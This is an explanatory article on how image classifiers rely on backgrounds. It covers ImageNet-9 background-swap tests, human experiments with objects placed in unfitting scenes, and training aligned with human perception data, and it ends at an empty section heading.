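# Background reliance in image classifiers and whether human-aligned training reduces it

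## Image classifiers, context and what makes a background cue spurious

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled photographs rather than from a programmer. Cows in these photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can label them well partly by detecting grass, but it may then miss a cow on a beach. Background reliance is how much a model's answer changes when the background changes and the object stays the same. Some researchers have tried to reduce it with human-aligned training, which adds data on human perception to the usual labels.

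### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, or about 150,000 at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. The numbers pass through layers that combine their inputs using adjustable weights. The last layer produces one score per class, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. The label applies to the whole image, and nothing in this procedure marks some pixels as animal and others as background.

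Most models in this literature use one of two designs, which differ in how they combine distant parts of an image. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture, so each unit in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine these into larger ones. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured this in ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs, and found that the area affecting each unit is highly local at first and grows gradually. Small areas can still be enough to classify many images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a CNN whose units never receive more than a 33-by-33-pixel patch, which can contain background such as grass as easily as part of an animal's hide. The network had the right class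 among its top five guesses for 86.4% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet.

The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra list, the class token, at the front. In every layer, self-attention lets each patch take in information from every other patch, in amounts that the network computes from their contents. Grass in one corner can therefore affect the representation of an animal in the opposite corner from the first layer on. A small final classifier produces the label from the class token alone. Raghu and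 colleagues found that early ViT layers mix short-range and long-range connections, but that large ViTs trained on ImageNet without pretraining on a larger dataset did not learn the short-range ones.

### What standard training minimises

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the weights to make the average error on the training photographs as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

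Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *f* the network and *ℓ* the penalty for one answer. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

The training objective has no term for which part of the image the classifier uses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) notes that minimising average error also favours any feature that is informative on average, whether or not it has anything to do with the object.

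The usual test does not reveal when a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows. Researchers normally shuffle a collection of photographs before splitting it into training and test sets, so both sets have the same share of cows on grass, and relying on grass improves the test score too. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling destroys the one piece of information that would expose this reliance, namely how the share of cows on grass varies from place to place.

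### A cow on grass, then on a beach

Context, or background, is everything in an image outside the object that the label names. The standard example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment about a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, though later papers sometimes describe the network as if it had been built. Because the original example rests on three photographs, it works better as an illustration than as a measurement.

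A hypothetical example shows when context helps a classifier and when it misleads. Suppose a training collection has equally many cows and camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 10% on sand, and the reverse for camels. Grass then gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "cow". Suppose also that the animal's outline in a blurred photograph gives odds of 3 to 1 for "cow", a probability of 75%. If outline and background are independent for a given animal, the odds multiply. On grass they become 27 to 1, which raises the probability to 96%. If the same blurred cow is on sand, the odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the classifier answers "camel". In a sharp photograph with outline odds of 99 to 1, the odds on sand are still 11 to 1 for "cow".

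So context matters most when the object is hard to make out, and using it is not in itself a mistake. If every picture in this imaginary collection were as blurred as the first, the best rule would be to always go by the background, which would be wrong on 10% of pictures, compared with 25% for the outline. A real network, however, may give the background far more weight than its accuracy justifies.

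Real systems also gain from context. In *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019) asked people where a car or a person might appear in scenes that contained neither, and how likely each was to appear there. They modelled these expectations and added the predictions to the confidence scores of existing networks, which raised one network's accuracy at detecting cars from 82.4% to 86.2%. Systems still depend on context. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found that accuracy drops by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points when objects appear on plain or noise backgrounds instead of in their natural scenes.

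### When a link counts as spurious

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class, so the link can break elsewhere. Write *Y* for the label and *B* for the background. The background is a spurious cue in this sense when

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid B) \neq P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid B)$$

In the invented collection, P(cow | grass) is 0.9. In a region where cows and camels are equally common, but 30% of the cows and 70% of the camels stand on grass, it is 0.3, so grass there is evidence for "camel". *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* likewise defines an unstable feature as one for which the probability of the label given the feature depends on the environment the data come from.

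A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, and not every shift concerns backgrounds. Suppose cows and camels keep their usual backgrounds, but camels become nine times as common as cows. P(cow | grass) falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the probability of "cow" given the animal's outline falls too, so the change isn't specific to backgrounds. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) avoids this problem by conditioning on the label instead. It splits the image into a core part and a spurious part, and requires that, given the label, the distribution of the core part stay fixed while that of the spurious part changes. In this example, cows would look the same but appear against different backgrounds.

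Which features should count depends on the task, and neither formula determines it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird photographs, where water is spurious if the label is the type of bird but relevant if the label is the habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water birds living on water, from those introduced by how the pictures were collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird photographs. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

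Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and counted the reasons given: the correlation fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53). A paper could count more than once. Only 12 used the statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a fish, labelled "tench". The angler counts as background only because the list of labels does not include anglers.

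This disagreement matters for human-aligned training, which treats the cues people use as a guide to which cues will hold up on new data. The two often coincide, but a cue that nobody notices may be perfectly reliable, and people themselves have strong and systematic expectations about scenes, as Katti and colleagues measured.

Background reliance is also distinct from texture bias, which is a preference for an object's surface pattern over its shape. A model that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may be using only pixels on the cat. The original test of texture bias, by Geirhos and colleagues, started from objects on white backgrounds. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the method for transferring the skin pattern also spread it over the background, which strengthened the texture signal. When they instead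 suppressed one kind of cue at a time, a standard ResNet kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and only 28% without local shape.

### Two ways to train on human data

Human-aligned training can take many technical forms, but a common one adds a second term to the average error:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \, D(\text{model}, \text{human})$$

*D* measures how far the model departs from the human data, and λ sets how much that departure costs.

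A saliency map estimates how much each region of an image matters to a model's answer. In attribution alignment, people mark, click or look at the regions they consider important, and training pushes the model's saliency map towards those regions. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used maps from an online game in which players select the parts of an object that another player needs to recognise it. The players chose less context than the networks did and concentrated on object parts, such as an animal's face or the spade of a shovel. This difference is the reason to hope that attribution alignment reduces background reliance.

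Representation alignment trains a network using human judgements about which images are alike. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how similar the images are to the network. Training moves these similarities closer to the human ones. Researchers often collect the human judgements by showing people three pictures and asking for the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that scaling up ImageNet models raises their accuracy without consistently bringing them closer to human similarity judgements, and that the training objective affects this alignment more than the architecture does.

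*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary ViT represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After training on human-like judgements, the model represented lizards as similar to other animals. This training doesn't identify which pixels belong to the lizard, so any effect on background reliance must be indirect.

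### What would show that a model relies on the background

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the background, keep the object the same, and check whether the model's prediction changes. The main worry is that pasting an object onto a new background leaves odd edges and lighting, which could confuse a model by themselves. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, address this by comparing two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have these flaws, so a gap in accuracy between them comes from what the backgrounds indicate about the class. Bersch and colleagues extend the comparison from two conditions to a scale of how related the background is to the object. Across 35 models, accuracy falls by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related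 backgrounds, and the decline persists after controls for the object's size and position and for visible seams. Background swaps can show whether, and how strongly, predictions depend on the background for the objects and scenes tested, but not which part of the scene is responsible.

A saliency map estimates which parts of an image affect the model's output, whereas a background swap does not locate them. Most methods estimate how the class score would respond to small changes in each pixel. They need no altered photographs, so researchers can use a map to find regions they had not thought to test. Fel and colleagues separate *where* the important features are from *how* an observer combines them into a decision, and a map addresses only the first. Attribution alignment uses the map as its training target, so a better-looking map afterwards shows only that the training met that target. A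 separate test is needed to check whether the model's answers still depend on the background.

Accuracy under distribution shift is the evidence closest to what users care about, but it is also the hardest to trace to a cause. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the same cameras and 41% of pictures from nine other sites in the region. To test whether the scenery was responsible, they repeated the experiment on pictures cropped to the animal. Errors fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at the original ones. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and cropping removes none of these differences. Muttenthaler and colleagues report gains of up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that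 models tend to get wrong and people find easier. Those gains show that the model is more robust, but they may not come from relying less on backgrounds, because a photograph can be hard for many other reasons.

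## Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs: ImageNet-9

Measuring background reliance on ordinary photographs requires many pictures of the same objects in different surroundings. Xiao and colleagues built such a collection from ImageNet in 2020 and called it ImageNet-9. The accuracies they reported are for networks of that year, but researchers were still using the test images in 2026.

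### How the test sets were built

To help cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, Xiao and colleagues used bounding boxes already drawn around the objects. Too few photographs had boxes to keep all the original classes, so they merged 370 of the 1,000 classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept pictures with exactly one box, which left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They traced each object's outline with an algorithm called GrabCut, then checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs.

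They then made seven altered versions of the set. In the names, FG stands for foreground (the object) and BG for background.

| Test set | Object | Background | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original | Background, object's rough size |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of the scene | Original | Background, object's rough size |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original | Background, object's outline |
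| Only-FG | Original | Black | Object |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From a photograph of the same class | Object and background |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From a random class | Object |
| Mixed-Next | Original | Always from the next class on the list | Object, against a misleading background |

Xiao and colleagues covered each object with strips of background because software that generates a realistic filling could bring the object back. For instance, it might learn to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. The backgrounds in the three Mixed sets come from these strip-covered pictures.

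### The background gap

The background gap is the accuracy a model loses when the background stops matching the object's class:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

A ResNet-50 trained on a larger version of the set, which includes every ImageNet picture from the nine classes, scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 points.

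Comparing Mixed-Rand with the unedited photographs would overstate the effect. The same network scored 96.3% on the unedited photographs, 20.7 points above its Mixed-Rand result, but it loses 6.4 of those points when the object is on a different background from the right class. Using Mixed-Same as the baseline largely cancels out the effect of pasting flaws, such as rough edges and slivers of the old scene. The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand may be slightly too small, since about one in nine random backgrounds will come from the right class by chance.

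The choice of baseline can change which model looks best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares image encoders trained on pictures with text, adding a simple classifier trained on the unedited ImageNet-9 photographs. The paper's new method lost 17.2 points between the unedited photographs and Mixed-Rand, while SigLIP, an established method, lost 18.1. But the new method also lost less on Mixed-Same, the baseline for the background gap, so its gap is 11.3 points and SigLIP's is 11.1. The new method copes better with pasted images but doesn't rely less on the background.

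The next table gives results from Xiao and colleagues for ResNet-50 models trained on different images. "Background only" is accuracy on Only-BG-T, where random guessing among the nine classes would score 11.1%.

| Training images | Unedited | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, unedited | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 23.0 | 41.6 |
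| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 |
| Larger nine-class set | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

### What a network can do without the object

A network trained on ordinary photographs correctly classifies about two in five pictures from which the object has been removed. A ResNet-50 trained only on backgrounds (the Only-BG-T images) correctly classified 49.1% of the unedited photographs.

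Not all of this accuracy comes from the scenery, because the covered rectangle can still show the object's size, which is a clue to its class. A network trained on objects against black, with no natural backgrounds, reached 22.6% on Only-BG-T, well above chance but about half the accuracy of the ordinary networks. Newer models can still use backgrounds too. Bersch and colleagues found above-chance accuracy on backgrounds alone in all 35 models they tested.

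Xiao and colleagues also found that, for about 35% of images, the network trained on unedited ImageNet-9 photographs was right on the full picture but wrong once the object had a random background. They concluded that the network needs the background to classify these images. The 35% is probably too high because it compares unedited photographs with pasted ones, and the table shows that this network loses 12 points just from pasting onto a matching background. In only 3% of images, the original background misled a network that could otherwise recognise the object. Using the background therefore helps far more often than it hurts on photographs like those in ImageNet.

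### Searching for the worst background

Random backgrounds measure average reliance, so Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case by searching for backgrounds that made a network classify an object as the background's class. They found at least one such background for 87.5% of objects. Some backgrounds were much more effective than others. The strongest one from an insect photograph made the network misclassify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

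The 87.5% is the share of objects misclassified on at least one background from a large pool, not the rate at which such errors would occur in practice. The search also lacks a control like Mixed-Same, so some objects may be misclassified partly because they were cut out raggedly.

A search run separately for each image and model also gives every model a different test. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, instead fixed the hard combinations in advance. Li used twenty classifiers to find the hardest way to match eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, then tested that pairing on other classifiers with new photographs. Their mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random matchings of the same objects and backgrounds. So some of the difficulty is shared between models, though much of it came from two combinations, airplanes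 on buildings and trucks on the sea. For the twenty classifiers used to find the pairing, a building behind an airplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds lowered it by only 4.

### Training on random backgrounds

If a network uses backgrounds because they predict the label, training it on images where they don't should stop it. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand images. Its gap vanished, and its background-only accuracy fell to 14.6%. Compared with the network trained on unedited photographs, its accuracy was 18 points higher on Mixed-Rand and 22 points higher on Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from a wrong class.

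Training on randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy on unedited photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%, but most of that drop came from training on pasted pictures. The network trained on Mixed-Same images, which are also pasted but keep the link between background and class, scored 75.0%, so randomising the backgrounds accounts for only about 2 points of the drop.

Xiao and colleagues also showed saliency maps for two images. In both, the network trained on random backgrounds put more weight on the object. These maps agree with the swap test, but two examples are too few to show that saliency maps generally do.

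No other method tested worked as well. Training the network to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes did not help. In a dedicated comparison, more training data left the gap almost unchanged, although the table shows a smaller gap for the larger nine-class set (14.3 points) than for the basic one (20.2).

### As models became more accurate

In 2020 it was unclear whether networks had improved on ImageNet by making better use of backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found that, among networks trained on all of ImageNet, the more accurate ones generally did better on every altered set, including the background-only ones. But accuracy rose faster on Mixed-Rand than on backgrounds alone, and the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tended to shrink. That gap was 13.6 points for a small MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and 7.8 points for the most accurate network in their main comparison,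 which reached 80.0%.

The trend is only approximate. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.6%), but their gaps were 11.9 and 6.0 points. The trend was also measured on less accurate models than the best in Li's experiment, where classifiers reach up to 88.9%.

The gap can also shrink without the network becoming much more accurate on random backgrounds. In the table, training on all of ImageNet instead of the larger nine-class set cuts the gap from 14.3 to 6.0 points, but accuracy on Mixed-Rand barely changes, from 75.6% to 76.3%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on Mixed-Same. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. One possible contributor is that a network with 1,000 labels can choose one outside the nine classes, especially for an odd picture. It is safer to read the gap together with the two accuracies used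 to calculate it.

### Following the background through the network

*DECAF* (You, 2026) used ImageNet-9 to study what a model's reaction to a new background means, as well as how large it is. It gradually revealed pairs of images with the same object and different backgrounds to 72 models, and recorded how the difference between each model's scores for the two images developed. That difference can build towards its final value, move in the opposite direction, or appear midway and vanish by the end. Among cases where the total reaction was nearly the same size, the dominant pattern matched the model's separately measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for size alone.

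Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, asked where in the network the background's influence sits. They paired each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image of the same object in the same position, keeping only pairs where the new background clearly lowered the score of the model's original answer. They ran both images through the network. At one layer, they overwrote the values at the background positions of the Mixed-Same image with those from its partner, left the object's positions alone, and let the remaining layers finish. The result is the share of the swap's effect that this reproduces:

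$$W_l = \frac{z_{\text{same}} - z_{\text{overwritten at layer } l}}{z_{\text{same}} - z_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here *z* is the score of the original answer before softmax. Suppose that swapping the background in the image lowers the score from 10 to 6, and overwriting the background positions at some layer lowers it to 7. Then *W* is 3/4, so overwriting those positions still removes most of the background's influence. If overwriting leaves the score near 10, the influence has already spread to other positions.

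Wang and Lu define "lock-in" as *W* staying at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. On ImageNet-9 this happened in 83.8% of pairs for a ResNet-50 and 87.1% for a ViT, typically about two thirds of the way through the network. After that point, correcting the background positions has little effect on the answer, even though the background partly caused that answer.

A ViT predicts the label from the class token, which the overwriting never touches, so changing the patches after the last layer cannot affect the label. Since the architecture guarantees that part of the result, the informative part is how early the influence moves. In tests on other image sets, overwriting a wider area delayed lock-in, so lock-in doesn't mean that the influence has become permanent.

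A repair based on this adds a small network that picks a layer before lock-in and replaces the values at the background positions with an estimate of what they would be without the misleading cue. The ResNet-50's gap fell from 14.1 to 7.7 points and the ViT's from 13.1 to 7.0. This time the improvement came from Mixed-Rand, where the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on unedited photographs fell by only 0.2 points. Using one fixed layer for every image brought the ResNet-50's gap down to 9.6 points, so choosing the layer image by image accounts for less than a third of the reduction.

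A substantial limitation of the repair is that it needs a mask showing which pixels are background, so something else has to find the object first. The accuracies are also hard to compare with those from 2020. The unrepaired ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on the unedited photographs, about 20 percentage points below its counterparts in Xiao and colleagues' main comparison, so only the change within the study is informative.

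### Nine classes and cut-out objects

ImageNet-9 tests broad distinctions. Mistaking a dog for a fish counts as an error, but mistaking one breed of dog for another does not, and dogs and fish appear in very different places. Finer classes might make a network rely more on the object, so Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same images with either nine or 144 classes. The gap was 13.3 points with 144 classes, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine, so broad labels explain little of it. The effect of using only pictures with one box is harder to assess, because this leaves out many crowded scenes where other objects provide the context.

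Pasting is the more serious limitation. Comparing against Mixed-Same cancels the effect of editing flaws only if they are equally bad in both sets, which may not be the case. A fish cut from an underwater photograph keeps its bluish light, which matches another fish's background better than a living room. Part of the gap could therefore come from clashing light and colour rather than from what the background suggests about the class.

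Li's experiment gives some idea of how much pasting alone can affect accuracy. Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On the new photographs, this excluded 6 of the 20 classifiers. A shift of one percentage point is small compared with a gap of 14, but it is large enough to reorder two models whose gaps are 11.1 and 11.3.

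Xiao and colleagues also suggest that their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do. They did not test any people, and based this on people's ability to recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs.

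## People and networks on objects in unexpected scenes

Xiao and colleagues assumed that people rely on backgrounds less than networks do. Psychologists have tested people's reliance on backgrounds since at least the early 1980s, usually by showing them pictures for a fraction of a second. This is too short for viewers to move their eyes, and it makes the task hard enough to produce errors.

### Zebras in living rooms

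Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, reprinted an experiment that she and Mary Potter had published in 2004. They pasted a fitting object into each of 28 colour photographs of places, such as a sofa into a living room and a zebra onto an African plain. Then they swapped objects between pairs of photographs, which put the zebra in the living room and the sofa on the plain. Each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds before a scrambled image replaced it, and participants typed the name of the object. Answering "animal" for a zebra counted as wrong. Each of the twelve participants saw half the objects in fitting scenes and the other half in swapped ones, and never saw the same object or scene twice.

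The first group of participants named 82% of the objects correctly in fitting scenes and 68% in unfitting ones. A second group, asked to name the place, got 70% right when the object fitted and 54% when it didn't, so objects also influenced the perception of scenes. A third group saw the objects on plain white and named 91% of them correctly.

So even a fitting background cost people nine points, perhaps because an object on white has a clear outline, as Davenport and Potter suggest. Writing *A* for accuracy, the human pattern is

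$$A_{\text{none}} > A_{\text{fitting}} > A_{\text{unfitting}} \qquad (91\% > 82\% > 68\%)$$

If a network uses context as people do, it should show the same order, with steps of roughly the same size, when the task is about as hard for it as for people. The second step, 14 points, is the human equivalent of the background gap.

Some psychologists suspected that such effects came only from guessing. In earlier experiments, participants read a word such as "sofa" and then reported whether the picture contained one. People say yes more often when a sofa would suit the scene, even if there isn't one. When Hollingworth and Henderson corrected for this in 1998, objects that fit their scenes no longer had an advantage. Having participants type their answers largely avoids the problem, because they aren't shown a word that suggests one. Someone guessing from the scene would type "sofa" on seeing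 the zebra in the living room, and Davenport and Potter counted one such answer in 168 swapped trials. Many of the errors were blanks or vague descriptions. People may still have combined a glimpse of stripes with their knowledge of where zebras live, but that is a sensible use of context.

The direction of the effect also depends on the task. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 participants in total. When an object fit its scene, people were slower to detect changes and less accurate on a discrimination task designed to rule out guessing. A scene might therefore help people name an object while giving them a poorer impression of its details. Naming is the closest human equivalent of what a classifier does, so it is the fairest basis for comparison.

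### How stable the human figure is

In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) repeated the experiment in Italian with the original pictures, and accuracy dropped by 21 points instead of 14. They also noticed that some objects shared colours with their usual surroundings, such as a priest whose robes matched the church wall. To remove this advantage, they made a grey-scale set in which the fitting and unfitting objects had similar shapes, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. Accuracy still dropped by 13 points with this set.

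| Participants | Pictures | Fitting scene (%) | Unfitting scene (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Potter, 12 people | 28, colour | 82 | 68 | 14 |
| Munneke and colleagues, 12 people | The same 28 | 77.4 | 56.0 | 21 |
| Munneke and colleagues, 14 people | 56, grey-scale | 63.0 | 49.7 | 13 |
| Munneke and colleagues, 32 people, location cues on some trials | 60, grey-scale | 54.3 | 47.6 | 7 |

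The last row comes from a test of attention. On some trials a marker showed people where the object was, either just before the picture or along with it. The scene influenced their answers about as much with a correct marker as without one, so knowing where to look did not let people ignore the background.

### The same pictures, given to a network

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, ran pictures from both studies through VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell by 27 points when the scene did not fit the object, or by 20 points when any of its top five guesses could count as correct. They compared these drops with human drops of 14 and 13 points and concluded that networks are more susceptible to context than people.

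These numbers are weak support for that conclusion, though it may well be right. Jacob and colleagues could use only 40 objects, because 16 others had no matching ImageNet label, while the human figures come from the original experiments and include objects that the network was not tested on. Each of the 40 objects accounts for 2.5 points, so the network's drop exceeds the 14-point human drop by about five objects. It exceeds the 21-point drop among Italian speakers by two or three.

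Jacob and colleagues point out that the human error bars reflect differences between people, while the network's reflect differences between scenes. A standard significance test therefore can't simply compare the two. The conditions also differed, since people had 80 milliseconds and could leave the answer blank, while the network processed an intact image and always had to choose from 1,000 labels.

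The existence of the effect in networks is much better established than its size. Jacob and colleagues found it in four other trained CNNs but not in a VGG-16 with random weights, so it comes from training. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, found it in all 14 ImageNet-trained architectures they compared, both CNNs and transformers. They divide the drop by the sum of the two accuracies:

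$$\text{incongruence index} = \frac{A_{\text{fitting}} - A_{\text{unfitting}}}{A_{\text{fitting}} + A_{\text{unfitting}}}$$

The index accounts for starting accuracy, since a 14-point drop means more when accuracy is low. It is 0.09 for Davenport and Potter's participants and 0.12 for the grey-scale pictures, although the drops in points are almost the same.

### Taking the background away

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, tested people and networks on objects with no background, a fitting background or an unfitting one. Forty people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among 27 object names. The networks were ResNets with 6 to 152 layers.

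People again did best with the object cut out on white, then with a fitting scene, and worst with an unfitting one. The networks also did worst with unfitting scenes, but they did at least as well with a fitting scene as with the cut-out. The shallowest network did better with the fitting scene because it gets evidence from the scenery. White backgrounds are unusual in ImageNet, however, so part of the difference between people and networks may arise because networks handle such unusual images poorly. The comparison was also uneven, since people saw smaller objects in varying positions and the networks received larger, centred ones.

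A further test by Seijdel and colleagues supports the first explanation. Adding visual noise to the object alone lowered accuracy modestly when the scene fit the object and severely when it didn't. Adding noise to the background alone raised accuracy in unfitting scenes, so the networks were evidently using the background even when it misled them.

Unexpected scenes hurt the 152-layer network's performance less than the 6-layer network's, and the presence of a background mattered less for the deepest networks. Seijdel and colleagues describe this as the network learning to separate object from scene without being explicitly trained to. Training on cut-out objects sped up learning mainly in shallow networks, as expected if deeper ones already do some of this separation. They also slid a grey patch across the images and found that covering the background changed the correct class's score less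 in deeper networks. However, covering the object also changed the score less, except in unexpected scenes, so some of this effect is general robustness to missing pixels.

### Giraffes in arbitrary places

Polar bears are often found on ice, so a network that links the two might have learned something sensible about the world. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, tested whether a network would learn links that make no sense. They pasted six kinds of object, including buses, giraffes and umbrellas, into six kinds of scene, including deserts, glaciers and church interiors, and assigned each kind of object a different kind of scene. One training set paired objects and scenes at random, while in the others each object appeared in its assigned scene 58%, 83% or 100% of the time. They trained five copies of AlexNet, an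 early CNN, on each set.

After training, the researchers showed the networks objects on neutral backgrounds and scenes without objects, and measured how similar the internal responses were for every pair of pictures. They then correlated these similarities with a prediction that each object would resemble its assigned scene. The correlation was 0.01 when objects and scenes had been paired at random, and rose to 0.20, 0.27 and 0.32 as the pairing became more regular. A network can therefore come to represent a giraffe and a glacier as similar just because they appeared together in training images.

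Accuracy on validation images was 85% when the pairing was perfect and below 72% in the other three conditions. The link between object and scene was already present at 58%, so it can form well before it brings the full gain in accuracy.

Bracci and colleagues also scanned the brains of 19 people who looked at animals and scenes separately. Activity in visual cortex clearly distinguished animals from scenes, but the response to a polar bear was not detectably more similar to the response to ice than to jungle. Associations between animals and their habitats appeared in frontal and parietal regions, which support goal-directed behaviour. In four ImageNet-trained networks, these associations were strongest in the final layers, just before the label. The brain results suggest that people represent an animal fairly independently of its habitat before linking the two. The evidence for the later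 linking is weaker, because participants had to judge how often the things pictured occur together, which could itself have produced the association, and a whole-brain analysis did not confirm the shift between regions.

Katti and colleagues suggest why people might separate objects from scenes more easily than networks do. People often see a road with no cars on it, or watch a car drive out of view, so they can learn about roads and cars separately. Networks mostly learn from photographs that contain the labelled object.

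### Removing objects instead of backgrounds

Recent comparisons use vision-language models, which take in a picture and respond in text. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that scene context also affects these models, helping them identify objects that fit the scene and distracting them from objects that don't. It is less settled whether the models use context as people do. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026), in *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*, report that they do in object recognition.

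Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, found clear differences on a broader task. They started from 307 photographs and used an image generator to remove one object at a time, which produced 1,306 edited versions. They asked 227 people and 19 models to say in one sentence what was happening, and no person saw two versions of the same scene. The importance of an object *o* is how much the descriptions change in meaning when it disappears:

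$$\text{importance}(o) = 1 - \text{average similarity}(\text{descriptions with } o,\ \text{descriptions without } o)$$

To measure how similar sentences are, a language model converts each one into a list of numbers. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's description from "fishing equipment" to "a bunch of trash", so the rod was important to them. The models' descriptions changed more when a large white bird was removed.

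Two groups of about five people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes. The models' choices matched people's in 57% to 65%. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to large, central and visually striking objects, and less to human figures. Models that weighted large objects more heavily tended to match people less (a correlation of −0.61 across models).

These results are evidence about which objects shape a description, and only indirectly about backgrounds, because Wen and colleagues never removed sky, ground, walls or anything covering more than 30% of the picture. A low score can even indicate more reliance on context, since some models inferred the missing object from its surroundings and described it as if it were still there.

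Wen and colleagues also compared three kinds of saliency map with the effects of removing objects in one of the models. Removing objects with high saliency scores tended, if anything, to change the description slightly less, with average rank correlations between −0.24 and −0.34. The maps were a poor guide to what the description depended on, although the researchers had to merge a separate map for each generated word, which may have distorted the result.

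### What imitating people would leave in place

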